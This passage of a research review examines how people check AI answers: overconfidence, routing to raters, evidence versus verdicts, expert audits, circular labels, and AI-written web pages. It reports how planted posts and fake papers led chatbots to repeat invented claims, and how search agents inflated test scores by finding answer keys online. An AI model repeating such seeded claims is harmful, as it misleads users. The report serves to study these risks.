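Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether models' answers are correct when they sound certain. They had three models answer exam questions in five languages and express a level of certainty with each answer. Of the answers that GPT-4o gave with strong certainty, 15% were wrong, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 were wrong in 39% and 49% of such answers, and were about as accurate when they sounded doubtful as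 when they sounded certain.

The same researchers showed bilingual people only the opening words of an AI's answer to a difficult geography question and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up themselves. People relied heavily on confidently worded answers in every language. They were also more willing to rely on hesitant answers in Japanese than in English, perhaps because Japanese speakers hedge more often and readers take less notice of it. Models usually express no degree of certainty unless asked, and earlier work that Rathi and colleagues cite found that people rely on such plain answers even more than on confident ones. A rater who looks up only the answers that sound unsure will therefore check few of them, and with a model like Llama 3.1, the unchecked answers would be wrong about as often as the checked ones.

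## Experiments on what an assistant should show the rater

A chatbot usually gives its verdict on an answer together with its reasons, but a company building a checking tool for its raters can separate the two. For instance, it could show raters the web pages the tool found and hide its verdict. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared nine forms of assistance on the 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers described earlier.

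Gemini, then called Bard, had written the answers for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The checking model split each sentence into separate factual claims, searched the web for pages that supported or contradicted them, picked out the most relevant quotations, explained what these implied, and gave a verdict. To check that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, for example, it would look up how much vitamin C they contain and how much an adult needs. A program confirmed that the quotations matched the search results word for word.

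The checking model was itself a Gemini model, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained further on fact-checks written by people. It could therefore share some of the rated model's errors, although its web searches gave it a separate source of information. The study did not test a checking model from another company.

The checking model alone matched the reference label on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters matched it on 75.1%, although they could search the web themselves. The researchers recruited the raters through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and didn't select them for skill at fact-checking. Both figures combine true and false sentences, so they don't show how many of Gemini's errors the model or the raters caught.

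### Sending people the sentences the model is least sure about

People can still improve on a model that is more accurate than they are if they judge only the cases where it is likely to be wrong. To find these cases, Jain and colleagues ran the checking model 50 times on each sentence and discarded the runs with formatting errors, which left about 33. They took the most common verdict as the model's answer and the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as its confidence. If 20 of 33 runs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 61%.

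The model's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences. It was right on 60.5% of these, while a majority vote of the raters was right on 71.3%. Routing, which uses the raters' verdicts for these sentences and the model's for the rest, raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts.

Routing does not catch errors the model makes confidently. On these figures, the model was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, and about 125 of those were among the 1,638 that routing left to the model. Confidence here measures only how consistently the model gives the same verdict, and Tan and colleagues found that models repeat some errors every time. A model that has thoroughly learned a wrong dose of lisinopril would approve it in all 50 runs, so no rater would see the sentence.

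The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which may have made routing look better than it is. Later studies, which set their cut-offs on one group of questions and tested them on others, found little or no gain. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), routing between people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was about the same for wrong answers as for right ones.

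Jain has since left Google DeepMind to help start a non-profit, Sampura Research, and led a larger test there, reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). The test collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on eight sets of questions, covering facts, bias, deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. A perfect router, which picked the right answer whenever either Sonnet or the people had it, would have been right 78.0% of the time. People's errors were also less correlated with a model's errors (0.41) than Sonnet's errors were with Gemini's (0.60).

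Yet the routing methods scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better source alone, even when the researchers picked the best rule for each set-up after seeing the results. People could have corrected many of the models' errors, but the confidence scores didn't show which ones.

### Evidence without a verdict

The 280 uncertain sentences are also where an assistant is most likely to mislead a rater, since the checking model was wrong on about 40% of them. Jain and colleagues divided new groups of raters, averaging 72 people each, among ten conditions. One group had no assistant, and the other nine each saw a different version of its output. Three of the groups show the main pattern:

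| What raters saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the model's accuracy on these sentences. Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts did much better than unaided raters when the model was right and much worse when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy was nearly the same. Evidence-only assistance, which showed raters just search results and quotations, was the one form that helped when the model was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

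As in the experiment by Si and colleagues, agreement with the model was better evidence that the model was right when raters hadn't seen its verdict. Raters who saw only the evidence reached the model's verdict on 79% of the sentences it got right and at most 36% of those it got wrong, a ratio of at least 2.2. The ratio was about 1.6 for raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts.

The quotations seem to have mattered, because search results without them made no detectable difference. Raters who saw a verdict and a confidence score but no evidence over-relied on the assistant. Another group read one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. These raters didn't over-rely on the assistant, but they gained nothing when it was right, perhaps because they had so much to read. The researchers warned raters in several places that the assistant could be wrong,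 and also tried doubling the hourly pay of those who got at least 80% right. Neither measure prevented over-reliance among raters who saw reasoning and verdicts.

On its own, this experiment gives fairly weak support for showing raters only evidence. A gain as large as the overall one would occur by chance about 2% of the time in a single comparison, but the researchers made nine comparisons. Among raters who could earn the bonus, those with evidence scored 72.4% and those without scored 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment also groups results by whether the checking model's verdict was right, not by whether Gemini's sentence was true. A wrong verdict may approve a false sentence or reject a true one, so the results don't show whether the evidence helped raters catch Gemini's errors.

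Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, provide more direct evidence. They asked 162 Americans to judge an AI's answers to questions about three news articles on wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and a third saw an AI model's explanation. The reported accuracy and acceptance rates imply roughly these results:

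| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 91% | 74% | 85.7% |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 81% | 83.1% |
| AI explanation | 98% | 40% | 80.8% |

The difference in overall accuracy could have been due to chance, but people who read explanations caught only about half as many errors as those who read paragraphs. In the earlier formula, a/b is about 4.4 for paragraphs and 1.6 for explanations, so a rater's acceptance would raise the probability that an answer was right from 70% to 91% with paragraphs, but only to 79% with explanations.

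The experiment probably exaggerates the harm an honest checking model would do. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they actually asked the model that had written the answers to justify them. Even so, it sometimes explained that a wrong answer was wrong. A rater who asks a chatbot "why is this correct?" is doing much the same circular check.

Hiding the model's verdict may not help if its possible answers remain visible. Shi and colleagues showed people up to three answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason and none marked as the model's top answer. On questions that Sonnet alone got wrong, people's majority vote was right 20.6% of the time with these suggestions and 36.7% without them. On questions that Sonnet alone got right, the majority vote's accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the suggestions. When Sonnet's top answer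 was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list seldom picked the right one, and did so only 11% of the time on questions about deception. The researchers caution that these comparisons don't prove the suggestions caused the difference.

In the study by Xu and colleagues, showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on the questions where the model was least certain. The model alone scored 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting the model's correct suggestions, and they didn't clearly get better at overriding its errors.

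### Practice removed the benefit

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence-only condition with more ratings per sentence to take majority votes. These votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences. Combining them with the model's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, two percentage points higher than when unaided raters judged the uncertain sentences.

The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the unaided ratings came from the first round, when the raters were newer to the task, while the evidence-only repeat was open to everyone who had taken part before. In a later round, unaided raters scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. On the uncertain sentences they scored 74.1%, slightly above the earlier score of less practised raters who had evidence.

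Showing evidence to these practised raters made no detectable difference. With majority votes and routing, overall accuracy was 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it. On the uncertain sentences, raters who saw the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, were 70.0% accurate, compared with 74.1% for unaided raters. Learning may not explain all of the improvement between rounds, because weaker raters could have dropped out and some people may have seen the same sentences before.

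The later round is probably the better guide for companies whose raters do this work every day. The sentences covered whatever Gemini's users had asked about, so the raters had presumably become better at checking facts in general rather than in subjects like pharmacology or law. A few weeks of practice may therefore help a novice about as much as a good assistant does, although these raters still didn't match the checking model's 87.7%.

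### Specialists who audit an AI agent

In *DeepFact*, by contrast, an AI agent's verdicts and reasons helped specialists check AI-written research reports. In the first of four rounds, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden test claims was 60.8%. In each later round, the agent searched the literature and checked the same claims. When it disagreed with the current label, the specialist compared its reasons with the existing ones and changed the label only if the agent's case was stronger.

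The researchers used a more capable agent for each audit, ending with one based on GPT-5. They told the specialists that the agents and the specialists' own earlier verdicts could be wrong, but didn't tell them how good each agent was. Accuracy on the test claims rose to 80.4% after the first audit, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

The specialists didn't simply defer to the agents. The percentages that Huang and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of test claims in the first audit:

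| | Test claims | Specialist right before audit | Specialist right after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 104 | 64 | 96 |
| Agent wrong | 39 | 23 | 19 |
| Total | 143 | 87 | 115 |

The agent tried to correct 40 of the specialists' mistakes, and they accepted 32 of the corrections. It also disputed 23 of their correct judgments, and they changed only four. The specialists were right on 61% of the claims before the audit and 80% after it, while the agent alone was right on 73%. Few of the crowd experiments produced a result better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

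One reason is that the specialists and the agent made different mistakes. Both were wrong on 16 claims, close to the 15 or so expected if their errors were independent. All 16 stayed wrong in that round, because claims were audited only when the two disagreed. The later agents must have exposed at least a few of them, since only 13 test claims were still wrong at the end.

### Why verdicts helped the specialists

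Some of the contrast with Google's crowd raters comes from how often the advice was right. The checking model was right on 60.5% of the sentences in the crowd results, while the first *DeepFact* agent was right on 73% of the test claims. If the checking model had also been right 73% of the time, and crowd raters had responded to its right and wrong verdicts as they did in the experiment, they would have scored about 75% with reasoning and verdicts and 69% without help. Across all 1,918 sentences, assisted raters did better than unaided ones but worse than the model alone.

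On claims the agent got wrong, its advice lowered the specialists' accuracy from 59% to 49% and the crowd raters' from 61.5% to about 45%. The specialists benefited much more from good advice, improving from 62% to 92% on claims the agent got right, while the crowd raters improved from 71% to 86%.

Expertise could explain this. Someone who has published in a field can tell whether a paper the agent cites is relevant to the claim, while a novice may only be able to tell that it sounds relevant.

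The auditing task could also explain it. The specialists reached their own verdicts first, then had to decide which set of reasons was stronger. From the second audit on, they also had to write their own reasons for any change. Reaching a verdict first isn't enough, because the freelancers in the second study by Recchia and colleagues had also made an estimate before reading GPT-4's answer. Money is an unlikely explanation. The specialists had to pass the hidden test to receive full pay, but the bonus in Google's experiment didn't stop crowd raters from over-relying on verdicts.

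In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 crowd workers an AI's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites and asked whether they would use each verdict or do more research. The workers could click to open two documents the AI had relied on. They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and adding an explanation made no clear difference to either figure. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, although earlier studies had found that few people follow an AI's links.

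Verdicts may therefore do less harm when the evidence is readily available and the task is to judge the AI. But every group in the experiment saw verdicts, so the experiment can't show that they did no harm. People could also choose "do more research" without having to do any, which made it easy to reject a verdict, whether it was right or wrong.

The mix of test claims probably helped too. Huang and colleagues had planted errors in 120 of the 143, so a person who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%, more than the specialists did after the first audit. An agent that only made the specialists more suspicious would therefore have raised their accuracy.

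The planted errors were also ones that an agent can find by opening the source. One changed a figure from about one bacterial cell in 1,000 to one in 300, and another swapped the findings of two papers. The researchers invented these errors, so neither the specialists nor the agents could have learned them beforehand. Errors that a model makes on its own may be harder for an agent to catch, especially if the agent has learned the same mistake.

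The study was also small. The test set has 15 reports, and each specialist checked three, which implies only five specialists. No group checked the claims again without an agent, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. The study can't separate the effect of expertise from that of the procedure, because no novices did the same audit.

### When the reference labels come from the same tools

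These accuracy figures all depend on reference labels, and the labelers may use the same tools as the raters. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about drugs and gets ten wrong, and the labelers consult a similar chatbot and miss five of the errors. A rater who accepts every answer then scores 95 instead of 90. A pharmacist who rejects all ten wrong answers and accepts the rest also scores 95, because five of the correct rejections count as mistakes.

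*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured a similar effect on a subjective task, in which people assigned topic labels to quotations. It scored Meta's Llama against labels from people who had worked alone and labels from people who had reviewed Llama's suggestions. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a label or applies one wrongly. Llama averaged 0.79 against the reviewed labels, about 0.35 higher than against the independent ones. Several labels could reasonably fit each quotation, so people may have accepted suggestions they found defensible, though there is less room for that with a question about a drug's dose.

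The checking model in Google's study learned from fact-checks by people who followed a prescribed method. If the trained fact-checkers who set the reference labels used a similar method, part of the model's 87.7% score may reflect that similarity, including errors that both methods miss.

*DeepFact* carries a more direct risk, because its finished labels include corrections that AI agents proposed. Huang and colleagues used these labels to compare claim-checking systems. Their own agent, DeepFact-Eval, scored 83.4%, and the best competitor scored 69.1%. Versions of DeepFact-Eval had proposed corrections in two of the three audits. Their involvement probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because SmolAgents, the agent from the other audit, scored only 68.8%. The hidden test claims offer some protection, since the researchers had set the correct verdicts in advance.

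The researchers acknowledge that repeated audits could bias the labels towards the agents' habits. They plan to have specialists recheck the labels whenever updates have changed more than 5% of them.

The problem took another form in a test of DeepFact-Eval on ExpertQA, an older set of AI answers labelled by experts. Specialists re-judged 30 claims on which DeepFact-Eval and the original label disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. The original labels may well have been wrong. But the specialists were allowed to use search engines and AI tools, so some of them may have reached the same conclusion as DeepFact-Eval because they consulted a similar model. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, warns of a similar risk, which it calls "circular validation".

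### What the chosen evidence leaves out

Evidence-only assistance hides the model's verdict from the rater, but the model still chooses the evidence. In Google's study, the quotations came from a run that had reached the model's final verdict, so they probably favoured that verdict. A model that wrongly approved 40 mg as a starting dose of lisinopril could quote the line that gives 20 to 40 mg as the usual daily range and leave out the line that sets the starting dose at 10 mg. A word-for-word check would miss the omission because the quotation itself is accurate.

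This bias did no detectable harm in the experiment, but the raters could see the search results that the model hadn't quoted and could run their own searches. A company that showed only the quotations, or gave raters only three minutes, might see a different result. The search results may also include pages that AI models wrote.

Short extracts are a particular problem when an answer draws on several parts of a source. Irons and colleagues found no clear difference between their groups on simple answers, such as a study's location. On lists and summaries, people who could read the whole article were clearly more accurate than those who read an explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than those who saw three paragraphs, but this difference could be due to chance. People who saw only the paragraphs accepted fewer of these answers, perhaps because they rejected what they couldn't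 confirm.

An accurate quotation can also mislead if the quoted source is wrong. One AI-written report in *DeepFact* said that researchers had proposed training special models to evaluate long texts, and cited a paper. That paper said an earlier team had proposed such a model, so DeepFact-Eval marked the claim as supported. A human checker looked into the earlier team's work and found that the team had used existing models as judges instead of training one. A rater who saw only the quotation would have had good reason to accept the claim.

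## AI-written text in the search results that raters read

A rater who checks answers only against web pages may still be reading text written by the model they are rating. Suppose a chatbot gives the starting dose of lisinopril as 40 mg instead of 10 mg. The owner of a small health website has the same chatbot write a guide to blood-pressure drugs and publishes it, with the wrong dose, under an invented doctor's name. A search engine ranks the page among its top results or repeats the dose in an AI summary. A rater judging the chatbot's answer then searches for the dose, finds 40 mg on what looks like a medical site, and marks the answer accurate.

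Any of these steps can fail. The chatbot may give the right dose when it writes the guide, or the search engine may rank the manufacturer's page first. So the claims that AI text is common online, that raters often read it, and that it leads them to wrong verdicts each need separate evidence.

### The same loop through Wikipedia

People created loops like this long before chatbots. Casio released the F-91W watch in 1989, but in 2009 someone gave the year as 1991 in the watch's Wikipedia article. The BBC repeated the error in a 2011 article, which made it hard to remove because Wikipedia's editors usually treat the BBC as a reliable source. The correct year returned only after an American television station described the mix-up in 2019. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this process "citogenesis".

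Wikipedia keeps a dated record of every edit, which makes such errors traceable. In 2023 the linguist Ben Zimmer traced "fluffle", a supposed word for a group of rabbits, to an edit from 2007. Chatbot conversations are private, so outsiders usually can't find where a model first made a claim. Two website owners who ask the same model about lisinopril can also publish the same wrong dose without copying each other. The model will probably word its answer differently each time, leaving a rater who finds both pages with no shared phrase to suggest a common origin.

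### How much of the web is AI-written

Researchers use detectors to estimate how much text is AI-written. Detectors are programs that look for wording that AI models use more often than people do. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran a detector called Open Pangram on 490,000 English-language pages for the Pew Research Center. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the same detector on 5.1 million pages in many languages, and a second detector on the English ones. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole websites and counted those whose text is mostly AI-written with little human input. The marketing firm Graphite looked only at new articles, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

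| Study | What it counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| He and Govindan | English sites archived January to July 2026 | 20.9% |
| Graphite, in Axios | New English articles since early 2025 | about 50% |

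The estimate by Visokay and colleagues is more than double Pew's 10%, although both teams used Open Pangram and sampled the same public archive, Common Crawl, a month apart. Visokay's team corrected for the detectors' errors, including the AI text they miss, and left out pages with very little text. These two choices may explain much of the difference. Both teams counted pages that AI had only edited. Pew's 35% covers only the 10% to 15% of pages that carry a publication date.

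Graphite found that the AI share of new articles had stopped growing, while Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages had grown faster since January 2025, by about eight percentage points a year. Both can be true because, if half of new pages are AI-written, the AI share of all pages will keep rising towards half as new pages replace or outnumber old ones.

AI text is less common on the sites a careful rater would choose. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many important sites link to them. They found AI-written or AI-edited text on 11.6% of pages in the highest-ranked group, which includes Harvard and the European Union, and on 27.5% in the lowest-ranked group, which consists of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Pew found signs of AI on about 9% of .com pages in 2026 but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. A rater who opens official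 prescribing information is therefore much less likely to be reading AI text than one who opens an unfamiliar health site.

Detectors are better at estimating how many pages in a set are AI-written than at judging a single page. Pew Research Center compared Open Pangram with its maker's commercial detector. The two agreed on 96% of pages, but both classed most pages as human-written. The published agreement statistics imply that they agreed on slightly fewer than half of the pages that at least one of them flagged as AI-written.

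Text from newer models is also harder to detect. He and Govindan's method, which uses the free detector Binoculars, wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human-written sites. But it missed all 67 sites they created with the website builder Wix in September 2026, and every test site they made with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial Pangram detector correctly classified 660 posts from the new Wix sites and 660 pages from 2014, but running it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

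Several teams using different samples and methods found that AI text is common online, so the evidence for this is strong. The exact share is uncertain.

### What a search turns up

He and Govindan also searched Bing for 10,000 titles from the how-to site wikiHow between February and August 2025. They could classify 18,169 of the sites in the results, and 13.6% of these were mostly AI-written. At least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of searches and in the top 20 for 63.5%. The true figures are probably higher, because the detector misses some AI-written text and they couldn't classify many of the sites.

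Some of these sites would be hard for a rater to recognise. He and Govindan found 18 sites that shared one advertising account and had together published over 290,000 posts. Each site credited all its articles to one fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait. An old web address doesn't show that people wrote a site's current content, since about two-thirds of the mostly AI-written sites in Bing's results had existed before 2023. For example, CGS.org once belonged to the Center for Governmental Studies, a non-profit, and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

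Raters who use a chatbot with web search will find AI-written pages among its citations. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked four of these chatbots 712 questions about health, politics and the environment, then ran a commercial detector on the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could collect. The detector flagged about 16% as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These figures may be underestimates. Journalists had identified seven sites as AI-written, and the detector missed 31% of the articles from those sites, assuming AI wrote them all.

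Among the AI-written sources, 28 came from factually.co, a self-described "AI-powered research tool". A rater who asks Copilot to check an answer could therefore get a citation to another AI's research. Others came from a US government archive of medical papers, so even a .gov address doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't test whether the AI-written pages were accurate.

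Google's AI Overviews have a similar problem. *User First Intelligence* (2026) reports on a study by Kakimov and colleagues of searches on subjects such as health and money, where a mistake can do serious harm. The study found that the summaries cited AI-written pages more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers allowed for search rank. But *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that the sites cited in AI Overviews were more credible than the other sites on the first page of results. Both findings can be true, since a credible site can publish AI-written text.

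People rarely open the sources linked in AI summaries. In a 2025 study by Chapekis and Lieb, users clicked one of these links on only 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary. Paid raters may click more often because checking is their job.

There is good evidence that people who search the web come across AI-written pages, but the evidence about raters is indirect. These studies used searches that researchers had chosen or collected, and none recorded which pages paid raters opened. Raters given evidence-only assistance can also come across AI-written pages.

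### Whether ranking systems favour AI text

Older search systems rank pages mainly by the words they share with a query. Newer ones also use neural retrievers, models that turn queries and pages into lists of numbers to compare their meaning. To test whether search systems favor human or AI text, researchers have an AI model rewrite a person's passage with the same meaning and see which version ranks higher.

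Early experiments found that neural retrievers preferred AI-written versions of a text to human-written ones. Later work suggests that this depends on how developers train the retrievers. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) tested a retriever called E5 before and after its developers trained it on examples of relevant pages. On a scale where negative scores mean a preference for AI text, E5 scored −117 on a set of scientific claims and +51 on a set of general questions before this training. Afterward it scored −23 and −29, so it preferred AI text on both sets, though less strongly than it had on the scientific claims. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which covers 13 retrievers and 14 datasets, also links the bias to this kind of training. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval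 Models?* (2025) found no consistent preference in systems that match words.

Commercial search engines combine many signals, so these laboratory results may not apply to them. In He and Govindan's Bing searches, sites with mostly AI-written text had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for other sites. Bing seems neither to have favoured these sites nor to have pushed them far down the results. For a rater, this lack of filtering probably matters more than a slight preference for AI-written sites would.

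### The dispute over Google's AI Overviews

In April 2026 The New York Times published a test of AI Overviews that it had commissioned from the AI start-up Oumi. Oumi put 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual knowledge, into Google Search. GPT-5 compared each overview with SimpleQA's answer. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, then checked whether the cited web pages supported each statement.

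According to the newspaper's report, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, 85% of the overviews were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the cited pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. By Oumi's count, only 39% of the later overviews were both correct and fully supported.

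In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz reports Google's reply that the study "uses one AI to grade another", relied on a test full of errors, and didn't reflect real searches. The last point is fair because SimpleQA includes only questions that led GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 to make errors, so the 9% error rate probably doesn't apply to everyday searches.

The objection to AI grading applies less to the accuracy figures, because GPT-5 was given SimpleQA's answer and only had to decide whether the overview matched it, which is much easier than knowing the fact. Errors in SimpleQA would usually make Google look worse, because a right overview would fail to match a wrong answer. They would make Google look better only where SimpleQA and the overview repeated the same mistake, which is possible because SimpleQA's writers found their answers on the web. Oumi replied that Gemini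 models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version of it are within about three percentage points of each other.

Oumi's figures on unsupported statements are less reliable. They depend on the judgments of the company's own model, and its staff checked only a small sample of these by hand. Oumi also looked only at the passages that each overview linked to, while Google's system may have used more text. In Oumi's test, the cited passages did not support a third of statements. In their audit, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery split AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. The two studies used different questions, but Oumi's figure is probably too high for ordinary searches.

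The dispute shows how hard it is to avoid circular checks at this scale. Checking thousands of summaries by hand is expensive, so Oumi used AI models, and Google could then dismiss the result because AI models had produced it. A larger sample checked by people against original documents would be more convincing.

A rater who follows the links in an AI answer can still be misled. In one of the errors, an AI Overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. It cited a Facebook post that didn't give the opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. A rater who saw 1987 in the Wikipedia article could have taken it as confirmation. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, and a Jamaican newspaper reported it the next day.

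### Chatbots that repeat AI-written or planted pages

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, comes closest to a complete AI loop, because an AI model writes its articles and other companies' chatbots cite them. The Verge's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* reports that ChatGPT, Perplexity and several Google and Microsoft products cite it. A rater who uses ChatGPT to check an answer by xAI's chatbot, Grok, could therefore get text from xAI's own encyclopedia. This must still be rare. A researcher at the marketing firm Profound told The Verge that Grokipedia received only 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations, though the share was rising. Those figures don't measure how often the cited articles were wrong.

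In other cases, people planted the false claim. Researchers led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström in Sweden invented an eye disease called bixonimania and described it in fake papers. Chatbots then presented it as real, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the fake papers in a journal article, which the journal later retracted. Before the retraction, a rater who searched for the disease could have found a peer-reviewed article that seemed to confirm a chatbot's answer.

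Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, measured how quickly this can happen. They published posts about a concept they had invented, and eight of ten AI search services cited the posts within seven days. They also paid a marketing company $14 to promote another invented topic. The company published 13 posts, and one service cited its material within an hour. Citation depended heavily on where the posts appeared. On one topic, even 40 posts on their own WordPress blog remained uncited after a week.

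An invented subject is an easy target because, unlike lisinopril, it has no official page to compete with the false one.

Studies of Russian propaganda support the same conclusion. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false stories from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites, in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard based its questions on false stories the network was known to spread. In a small study for the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of answers and cited sites linked to the Kremlin in 8%. They attributed these cases mainly to "data voids", subjects that reliable sources have covered little, and found little evidence that the network had manipulated the chatbots more broadly.

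Raters may encounter subjects with few reliable sources more often than other people do, because a company that wants to find its chatbot's weaknesses has good reason to include obscure questions. A novice is unlikely to know when reliable sources on a subject are scarce.

### When a search finds the answer key

Search can also distort tests that compare checking tools. If a test's answers are online, a model or person who finds them will look better at checking than they are. Han and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) examined AI search agents on three tests, including GPQA and SimpleQA. For about 3% of questions, the agents found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked that site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. A leak this small changes an overall score only slightly, but it could matter when comparing two tools with similar scores.

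This problem also affects the most striking evidence for replacing open web search with a curated collection of sources. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study led by Matthew DeVerna that tested 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims. The models had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had given each claim. The researchers scored them with macro F1, which weights each rating equally and reaches 1 for perfect predictions.

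Without outside sources, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Step-by-step reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models rarely found useful sources. Giving the models the most relevant summaries from a database the researchers had built raised scores by an average of 233%. The best model reached 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the database.

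The database consisted of summaries of PolitiFact's articles, and the reference labels were PolitiFact's ratings. A model that received the right summary could learn PolitiFact's reasons, and perhaps its conclusion, without checking anything itself. OpenAI's models often cited PolitiFact when they searched the web, which may also explain part of their improvement. The study shows that models can make good use of a relevant, reliable source when they receive one, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would handle claims that nobody has checked yet.

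A curated collection would work best for raters on settled questions. A company could give them a library of official prescribing information, which would exclude the AI-written health site, and raters wouldn't have to recognise a good source themselves. The library would need regular updates, and it couldn't help with a drug it didn't cover. An error in it would also reach every rater who used it.

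### Whether AI-written pages make verdicts wrong

None of these studies measured whether AI-written pages cause raters to accept more wrong answers. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of raters the same AI answers and search tool, removing AI-written pages from one group's results, and comparing how many wrong answers each group accepted.

The indirect evidence is mixed. In the news experiments by Aslett and colleagues, people who saw many unreliable sites were more likely to believe false articles, but those experiments ended before ChatGPT existed. Dolezal and colleagues (2026) found that 35% of new websites contained AI-written or AI-assisted text by mid-2025. According to the abstract in infoDOCKET's *New Research* (2026), they found no statistically significant evidence that the growth of AI text had made the web less accurate. This is reassuring about AI-written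 pages in general, but their usefulness to a rater, like that of a checking model, depends on how often they repeat the rated model's own errors.

A simple calculation shows how much AI-written search results could matter. Suppose 80% of the rated model's answers are right, and a rater reads one page about each answer. Suppose also that human-written and AI-written pages both confirm 90% of the right answers, but human-written pages repeat 5% of the model's errors and AI-written pages repeat 50%.

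| AI-written share of pages | Wrong answers the page confirms | Confirmed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 98.6% |
| 14% | 11.3% | 97.0% |
| 50% | 27.5% | 92.9% |

If 14% of pages were AI-written, close to the share of sites that He and Govindan found on Bing, a page would confirm more than twice as many wrong answers as it would with no AI text online. A confirmed answer would still very probably be right. The 5% and 50% are only assumptions, and the effect would be smaller if AI-written pages came from models that make different mistakes, or for a drug like lisinopril, which has official pages that are easy to find. The risk is greater for something like a new dietary supplement, where sellers may have used a chatbot to write most of the pages a rater finds.

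## Reports of raters using AI at work

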